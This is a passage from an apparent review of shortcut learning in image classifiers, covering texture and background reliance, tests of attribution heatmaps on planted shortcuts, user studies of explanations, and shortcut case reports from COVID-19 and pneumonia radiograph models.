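Part of the dispute is also over the definition of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern with similar statistics throughout, so a picture filled with bottles is a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and would probably call the outline of each bottle local shape. Both groups find that training can change which cues a network uses, but they still disagree about how much surface detail matters in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues have more direct evidence on this, despite the uneven filters, because they tested photographs without conflicting cues.

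Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both designs. They argue that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture, which is consistent with the problem with the smoothing filter. They also found that people agreed much less about which texture a cue-conflict image contained (an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect) than about which shape it contained (0.73). The shape-bias formula also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

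Kim and colleagues therefore made separate pictures containing only shape or only texture. They used ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This doesn't show which cue it would favour in a class where both are distinctive, because each class was chosen for only one of them. But ImageNet-trained convolutional networks do use shape where it is distinctive, since they correctly labelled 46% of the shape-only pictures on average when choosing among all ImageNet's classes.

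The training data can also change which cue matters. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of image. Removing colour hurt performance most distinctively on medical images, and smoothing texture hurt it more on aerial and satellite images than on everyday photographs.

### Exchanging foreground and background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They sorted the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one test set, each background came from another picture of the same class, and in a second set it came from a random class. Both sets were cut and pasted in the same way, so the difference between them is a better measure of reliance on background than a comparison with the originals. One ImageNet-trained network scored 96.2% on the originals,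 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. By this measure, reliance on background accounts for 6 points of the 20-point drop from the originals to the random backgrounds.

The difference was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for those trained on only the nine classes. The researchers checked whether finer classes or more training pictures explained the smaller difference in the first group, but found no evidence for either.

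Two other figures from the same work sound more alarming. About 35% of test pictures seemed to require their background, because the network got the original right and the version with a random background wrong. This figure is probably too high, since damage from pasting can produce the same pattern. The researchers also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network name the background's class. That result shows what an adversary could do, but it is weak evidence of how often backgrounds cause mistakes in normal use.

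### Airplanes, dogs and trains

Averages over nine classes can't show whether the problem is confined to a few objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared accuracy with the same objects on plain grey. The classifiers chose among the eight object labels. The table shows the average change in accuracy across 20 ImageNet classifiers for five of the objects.

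| Object | Least harmful background | Most harmful background |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | snow or sea, +0.4 points | building, −2.1 points |
| Train | building, +1.3 | sea, −3.8 |
| Truck | sky, −0.5 | sea, −21.4 |
| Cat | concrete wall, −2.0 | grass, −23.9 |
| Airplane | clouds, −4.2 | building, −51.3 |

Airplanes fit the idea that networks neglect the object when its context is very predictive. They lost little accuracy against clouds or sky, but at least 27 points against each of the other six backgrounds. Dogs turn up almost anywhere, and changing their background made hardly any difference. (ImageNet also has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, and any of them counted as "dog", which makes that label easier to get right.)

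Few objects have a more predictable setting than a train on its tracks, yet the classifiers still recognised trains on grass or at sea. Predictive context may lead a network to learn a shortcut, but networks still seem able to recognise an object in a new scene if its features are distinctive enough. Rare combinations don't fully explain the results either. In the collection that supplied Li's pictures, 37% of the images with airplanes also show a building, although the classifiers had learned from ImageNet, where the proportion may differ.

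Li then used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to search for the hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds, in which each object had its own background. On new photographs, classifiers from the other half were 43.7% accurate with this pairing, compared with 50.3% with random pairings, so the weakness isn't limited to the classifiers Li used to find it. But airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea contributed most to the drop. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, it was only about 3 points.

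In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto backgrounds increasingly unlike their usual ones. All 35 models they tested lost accuracy, by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar backgrounds. Natural scenes caused most of the loss. Accuracy rose as the mismatch grew for some backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings.

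So classifiers don't always neglect shape. Most are somewhat sensitive to background, and the effect is very large for certain combinations of object and background. An auditor needs results for each class, because an average can hide large differences. Li's hardest pairing lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average compared with random pairings, but by about 23 points for airplanes.

### Photographs of objects in unusual places

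Pasted objects look artificial, so tests on real photographs are also useful. Kattakinda and Feizi tested eight models on their FOCUS collection. Accuracy fell by 21.6 points for CLIP and by up to 29.8 for a ResNet when the time of day, weather or location was uncommon for the object. Uncommon weather lowered it by 17 to 23 points, uncommon locations by 15 to 20, and night by 0 to 12. Fog and snow can hide the object, so the drop for uncommon locations is the clearest evidence of how context affects accuracy.

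A ResNet-50 labelled one photograph of a cat in water "brown bear". Its Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the wet brown fur but little of the head. An audit that checked only whether the heatmap fell on the object would have missed this mistake.

Kattakinda and Feizi also trained classifiers to recognise settings and ran them on ImageNet's training images. Dark scenes and bad weather were severely underrepresented, which suggests a coverage gap. The classifiers' labels are rough, since they matched people's judgements only 71% to 75% of the time.

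Benchmark photos differ from everyday ones in more than context. ObjectNet is a test set of household objects that people photographed at odd angles and in varied rooms, and networks score about 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the objects and gave the networks only what was inside. Accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 points, and for bananas it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Context accounts for only part of that gain, because cropping also makes the object larger and removes competing objects. A large gap to ImageNet remained even after cropping, and unusual viewpoints may explain some of it.

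### Heatmaps that stay the same when the context changes

If attribution maps measured reliance on context accurately, they ought to change when the context does. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, tested this with pictures whose objects they had outlines for:

context share = attribution outside the object / total attribution

With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 83.8%. Among the pictures it classified correctly, the context share was similar whether the background was original, from the same class or from a random class. Selecting only correct answers helps explain this similarity, because it leaves out many of the pictures in which the background misled the network. In misclassified pictures, the context share was about 20% higher.

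The result for blank backgrounds is more troubling, because more than 30% of the attribution still fell outside the object when the researchers replaced everything around it with black. The same happened with noise. Some of this may be spillover, since several of the methods produce coarse maps that blur across an object's edge. Adhikari and Mopuri see a more basic fault, which is that the methods assign importance to regions that contain no information.

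A context share of 30% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a shortcut. The measure seems more useful for comparing models. It was above 60% for a ResNet-50 trained on only the nine classes and below 40% for one trained on all of ImageNet, which agrees with the results Xiao and colleagues got by exchanging backgrounds. An auditor could first run the same pictures with blank backgrounds and use that score as the baseline.

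### Training on 5% of the pixels

All these tests start from a trained network, so they don't show whether the fault lies in that network or in its data. To investigate this, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trained new networks on only the pixels that were enough for an existing network to classify each image.

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps a network's confidence above a chosen level when all the others are masked. To find the most important pixels, the software repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels left unmasked, about 51 out of 1,024. People could label only 19.2% of the resulting images correctly. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for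 cases where a classifier relies on pixels that mean nothing to a person as strong evidence.

They then trained new networks on only the remaining pixels. One network design reached 92.49% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 92.52% when trained and tested on full pictures. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, about 6 points below the original network's accuracy on full pictures. The pixels that sufficed in ImageNet pictures were often near the border. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

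New networks trained on these pixels learned a rule that also worked on test pictures, even when the pixels came from a network of a different design. A quirk of the first network would have given the new networks nothing useful to learn, so the regularity must be in the pictures. Replacing the first network would not remove it, and the next network could learn it too.

The researchers used the first network to select pixels that supported its own answer, in both the training and test pictures. If the selected pixels tended to be on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could learn to predict that answer from their positions, whatever their colours, even if it had a different design. Training a network on the positions alone, with the colours removed, would show how large this effect is.

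Two experiments avoid the problem because neither used a network to choose which parts of an image to keep, so the information must have come from the dataset. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images still reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds with the objects removed, and these reached around 40% to 50%, compared with 11% for guessing. In one version, they filled the whole box around the object with pieces of background, so no outline remained.

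A dataset can contain many such regularities, and networks don't all learn the same ones. One CIFAR-10 network classified its own 5% remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same full images, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. An auditor who examines only one trained network may therefore miss shortcuts that another would learn from the same data.

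## Tests with planted shortcuts: do explanations find what is known to be there?

When an audit of ImageNet finds 160 spurious features, nobody can say how many it missed, because nobody has a complete list. Planted shortcuts avoid this problem. Experimenters add a cue, such as a tag, to the training pictures of one class and train a network. They check that the network uses the cue, usually by adding it to new pictures and counting how many of the network's labels change. Then they compute the explanation. If it doesn't point to the cue, it has missed a shortcut that is known to be there.

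Testers also need to run the method on a clean network, one that doesn't use the planted cue. A method that highlights every tag would find all the planted ones, but it would also raise a false alarm on every clean network.

Whether an auditor finds a planted tag depends a lot on whether they already suspect it. If they do, they can choose pictures that have one and check that corner of the heatmap, but otherwise they may never look at a picture with a tag.

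### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A more basic question is whether a heatmap depends on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of an ImageNet network with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output layer back to the input. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so a useful heatmap should have changed completely.

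The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap at every step. Its heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. Someone who sees a bird's outline in such a map could easily conclude that the network has recognised the bird.

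Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, and the other, integrated gradients, averages the gradients as the picture fades in from black before multiplying. The bird's outline stayed visible in both after many layers had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once. The multiplication explains why:

attribution of a pixel = value of the pixel × gradient

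When the gradient is multiplied by the input, a pixel with the value 0 scores 0 in any network, and a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score. The basic LRP rule gives the same result in a network of the usual kind without bias terms. In the invented network with inputs for noodles, rim and background, one more unit of noodles raises the network's output by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The noodle input is 2, and 2 × 5 = 10, which is the relevance that LRP gave the noodles.

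Later results were more favorable to some methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes LRP so that much of the bird's outline disappears when the weights are random. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to random weights. But passing this test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network, not that it highlights the right things.

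### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them.

The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that covered the background and left out the animal. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 when the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's own heatmap of the empty background. This standard is lenient because it makes the method's output part of the right answer. The researchers conclude that attribution can reveal a background shortcut.

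The heatmaps did not reveal wrong labels. After 10% of the training labels were flipped, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the heatmap from a network that had learned the right label for it (similarity 0.73 to 0.99).

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to the ideal map because high accuracy on empty backgrounds doesn't prove that the network ignores the animal. They trained a network on the same data and found that it did well with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both. A heatmap that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct, but the test would have counted it as an error.

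### Leaving the network no other cue

Zhou and colleagues solved this by making every other cue useless. They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and gave them random labels. Then they altered only the pictures with the positive label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring them, or changing their brightness or hue. The species no longer predicted anything, so a network with near-perfect accuracy had to be using the alteration. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall inside the altered region:

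share = attribution inside the region / total attribution

For pictures without the alteration, they measured the same region, because a missing watermark is also evidence about the label.

About 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave the region close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, where a random heatmap would score 40%. A watermark was often easier to detect when it was present than when its absence decided the label. Making the alteration more conspicuous didn't reliably help, except for SHAP with watermarks.

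They also tested partial reliance. Suppose a fraction r of the pictures keep their original labels, so that a network can get at most r of them right without using the alteration. If the network is nearly perfect, the alteration adds at least 0.5 to its accuracy when it comes first (from guessing to perfect) and at least 1 − r when it comes second. The average is (1.5 − r)/2. The total gain to divide is 0.5, so the alteration's Shapley share is at least

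1.5 − r

With r = 0.8, that is 70%. Because SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, the formula suggests that its share should fall as r rises. It did when the alteration was a watermark, but not for the other alterations.

### A network built by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoid training altogether. They had found that a network could reach 100% accuracy on its training pictures by using planted objects near the edge and ignoring the ones in the centre, which it was also meant to use. So they set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. It counts pixels of certain colours and returns the most common one. Each colour detector computes

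max(0, red matches + green matches + blue matches − 2)

where each match is 1 or 0. The result is 1 only if all three match, so the researchers know exactly which pixels count.

The settings strongly affected the results. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the replacement colour matched the picture's background, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black. LIME passed or failed depending on which algorithm divided the picture into superpixels. Grad-CAM passed when used to find pixels that support the label. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often couldn't tell whether they counted for or against the label.

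The same hand-built network shows that testing attribution methods on altered images can be misleading. Researchers often judge these methods by inserting or deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how the network's score changes. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the resulting rankings of methods had a correlation with the true ranking of 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When Zhang and colleagues made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do, the correlations dropped to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion.

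A hand-built colour counter is not much like a trained classifier, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a method works on real networks. Failing them is stronger evidence that it doesn't, because the task is so simple.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

None of these experiments separates auditors who know what to look for from those who don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, around this distinction. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in one class.

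To confirm that a network used the cue, they added the cue to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the label changed to the planted class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. As a rule of thumb, the researchers count scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as a weak resemblance and scores above 0.75 as a strong one.

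| Method | Hands, shortcut network | Hands, clean network | Dogs, shortcut network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture.) The shortcut columns alone make the methods look more successful than they are, because the clean networks, which hardly reacted to the tag, produced similar heatmaps. For dogs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely on the clean network than on the one with the shortcut. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it.

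With blur, the explanations instead missed the shortcut. The networks relied on the blur in the hand X-rays, and the researchers knew exactly where it was, but the explanations' resemblance to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21.

To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of untagged pictures from the two kinds of network. If the heatmaps are alike, the auditor can't detect the shortcut from them. For hands, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown shortcut. The lower figures support this only weakly, because they mean that the heatmaps did differ. But heatmaps from two clean networks might differ just as much, and an auditor normally has only one network to examine. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that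 some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing them.

Two other kinds of explanation also depended on prior knowledge of the shortcut. TCAV tests a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It finds the direction inside the network that separates those examples from others, then measures how the class score changes with a step in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarm on clean networks. However, the scores for ordinary concepts such as "wrist" did not reveal the problem, so the auditor had to think of testing "tag". The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. It ranked more tagged pictures near the top when the test picture had a tag, so the auditor still had to start with a tagged picture.

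### Bright watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) suspected that the false alarms occur because heatmaps mostly highlight whatever stands out in the picture, whether or not it helps to predict the label.

Researchers made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, one for each combination of five random splits and five random starts.

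The networks from the first set did learn the shortcut. They ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92% of the time on test pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but 79% of the time when watermarks were equally common on both animals.

They then divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages are equal. The table gives the mean ratio on cat pictures with a watermark for each explanation method, including two variants of LRP.

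| Watermarks in the training set | Integrated gradients | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Equally on both | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| None | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

An edge filter, which uses no information from any network, scored 1.79. On the same pictures without watermarks, all the ratios in the table fell to between 0.99 and 1.19.

The heatmaps therefore highlighted the watermark about as strongly when it was useless as when it was a shortcut, and most strongly in networks trained on images without watermarks. Across the first two kinds of network and five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned the shortcut explained 2% to 3%.

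In another test, Clark and colleagues reversed the number scale so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. This doesn't change what a person sees, and networks trained on the reversed numbers performed about as well. But LRP-ε and a gradient-based version of SHAP gave the watermark less attribution than the same area had without it. Multiplying by the pixel value would produce this result. A bright pixel with a value of 0.9 on the normal scale has a value of 0.1 on the reversed one, so the same gradient gives it a much lower score.

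A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with overall lightness as the planted shortcut. Performance fell from 97% to 64% when lightness no longer predicted the class, so the network had relied on it heavily. All but one of the explanation methods rated lightness as more important in bright pictures than in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned.

These results are convincing for the methods tested, but they don't show that the heatmaps were entirely wrong. The networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when half the test pictures had them (87%, down from 90%), so the watermark affected their output. A heatmap that highlights something distracting can correctly describe what influenced the score, but an auditor can't distinguish it from one that highlights a shortcut. Clark and colleagues used default settings and one simple type of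 network in each study, and they did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion.

A heatmap that highlights the food in a wok full of noodles and red peppers is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Colourful food has strong edges and high pixel values, so these methods would probably highlight it even if the network relied on the pan. A polished rim is also bright, so a highlighted rim doesn't prove that the network uses the shape. It would be better to compare the heatmaps with those from a network trained on equal numbers of woks and frying pans with food. If that network's heatmaps highlight the food just as strongly, the colours are probably responsible.

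The earlier findings about full woks and the horse with the copyright tag don't have this weakness, because the researchers edited the pictures and checked whether the labels changed.

### What people make of explanations

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background, so people were suspicious of the second but did not clearly reject it. They did reject a classifier trained on wrong labels (1, 2 and 1), but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, a sign that is missing when a classifier uses a shortcut on ordinary pictures.

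The later study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
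| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut classifier, although all three explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV scores rated it below the midpoint. People who saw influential training pictures gave a 3 in every case, so the pictures didn't help them tell the classifiers apart.

The rating may understate what people noticed. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly which features the model used.

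One study used pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, which differed in the position of their legs. The researchers also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal. Changing the legs reversed the model's answer in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for the irrelevant background.

Each of the 240 participants saw one of three explanations: a set of automatically discovered concepts, a series of counterfactual images, or a baseline grid of 50 ordinary pictures sorted into five columns by the model's score. The grid did better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals helped people identify some features more accurately. However, participants in an earlier 50-person test had struggled to find both biases with the grid.

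This contrasts with the driving study, in which only people who saw counterfactuals found the planted bias. Sorting the images by score may explain part of the difference. The invented animals also varied freely in every feature, which makes a sorted grid informative. If nearly every wok in a collection contains food, a grid of those pictures can't show how the model responds to a wok without food, but a counterfactual can, because it supplies that picture.

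### Replies from the defenders of explanations

Poor methods and settings partly explain the failures. Guided backpropagation was a bad choice for finding shortcuts, and integrated gradients needed the right background colour. But a real photograph doesn't come with a known background colour, as the hand-built network did. Similarly, Clark and colleagues point out that tuning LRP until it highlights the objects people have marked would favour the expected answer over an unexpected shortcut.

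*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves, including whether it depends on a spurious feature. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the picture and for a blank baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model.

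A complete attribution method can give the same result for two models that behave differently. Suppose a "wok" score depends only on the amount of noodles, from 0 to 1. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 10. In another, it rises from 0 to 12 at an amount of 0.8, then falls to 10. When the pan is full, a complete method must give the noodles an attribution of 10 in both models. But removing a fifth of the noodles lowers the score to 8 in the first model and raises it to 12 in the second. Running the models on the altered picture would reveal this difference.

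Another approach is to use concepts instead of pixels. TCAV, a concept-based method, had the best record in the X-ray and dog experiments, but only for visible cues that the user had thought to test. With software that discovers concepts automatically, users would not have to think of the cues themselves. Adebayo and colleagues checked the first step of one such method, which cuts pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Hinns and Martens had a similar problem with their planted watermarks.

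The best defence of explanations is that an auditor can use them to decide what to test next, which doesn't require them to prove anything. The discovery of the aeroplane borders with SpRAy is an example, but one success doesn't show how often this works.

Testing suspicions this way handles false alarms well, because an edit that leaves the label unchanged takes little time, but it doesn't catch misses, since nobody edits a feature they haven't noticed. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train models that are certain to use known features and check that their chosen method highlights those features. The X-ray experiments suggest that the dry run should include faint cues such as blur as well as obvious tags, and that the people reading the heatmaps should not be told what to look for.

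## Case reports from medical imaging

Researchers did not plant the shortcuts they have found in medical classifiers, so they have no known answer to check an explanation against. Instead, they usually test the classifier on images from another hospital, where the suspected cue may no longer accompany the disease. A large drop in performance suggests a shortcut but does not identify it. Attribution maps and edited images can then narrow down the cause.

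Many of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

In 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs, often taking the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and the positive ones came from an online collection of images from scientific papers and other web sources. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore also predicted the disease.

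DeGrave and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from the same sources as its training data, but only 0.76 on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the Spanish pictures scored 0.995 on new Spanish pictures and 0.70 on the others, although all the Spanish hospitals were in one region. The gap could arise because published figures may show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital pictures, but it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler networks did not transfer better either.

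The attribution maps came from a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using a single blank one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, and laterality markers, which are letters or tokens that identify the left or right side of the body.

The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often changed the markers and image borders too. They had learned from the two sets of images, not from the classifier, so their edits show how the sets differ. The classifiers reliably gave the edited images the opposite label. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, this result doesn't show which of them the classifiers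 relied on.

The researchers swapped the laterality markers by hand between a COVID-19-negative image and a positive one. The classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so its label stayed the same. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's score more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised its score, but not enough to change the label.

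The training set had a coverage gap, with no COVID-19 patients from the NIH hospital and fewer than 100 images without COVID-19 from the online collection. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021), DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check for shortcuts without a diagnostic model. It uses networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative pictures, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

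### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

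The first figure was inflated, so the drop doesn't show that the network got worse when it moved. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly 73% of the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that rule can't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both lower than its AUC in Indiana.

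The better evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
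| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the network performed at the hospitals that supplied its training images and the worse it performed in Indiana. In the first row, the underrepresented group is NIH patients with pneumonia, about 10 of the 10,000. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because the test set there had only 39 images with pneumonia. The score of 0.641 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps the interval for the balanced set.

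Zech and colleagues relied less on heatmaps than the COVID-19 study did. They computed them for a separate network trained to identify the hospital, which was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps therefore show that a network can recognise the hospital, but not whether the pneumonia network did so. They highlighted the corners and a metal laterality token, but painting out the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

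Using data from a single hospital doesn't solve the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient radiographs from its emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

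### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

A good score at a second hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. If the training images lack patients with a collapsed lung and no tube, a network could learn to look for the tube. It might then do well at any hospital, since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who most need the diagnosis.

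DeGrave and colleagues likewise argue that their COVID-19 networks could rely on shortcuts that also work on outside data. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher even on outside data. Some of the performance that the COVID-19 classifiers kept on X-rays from Spain could therefore also be due to shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of disease.

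The researchers' own figures suggest that neither example explains much of the outside score. In both datasets, the share of women was about 8 percentage points lower in the COVID-19 source than in the other, so a patient's sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54. Beam direction would have misled a transferred network, because images taken from the front were more common in the Spanish COVID-19 source (58% against 5%) but less common in the other dataset's COVID-19 source (26% against 40%). Patient positioning is a more plausible explanation because it differed in the same way in both datasets, but the researchers did not measure how much of the score it accounts for.

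### Ink and coloured patches on skin

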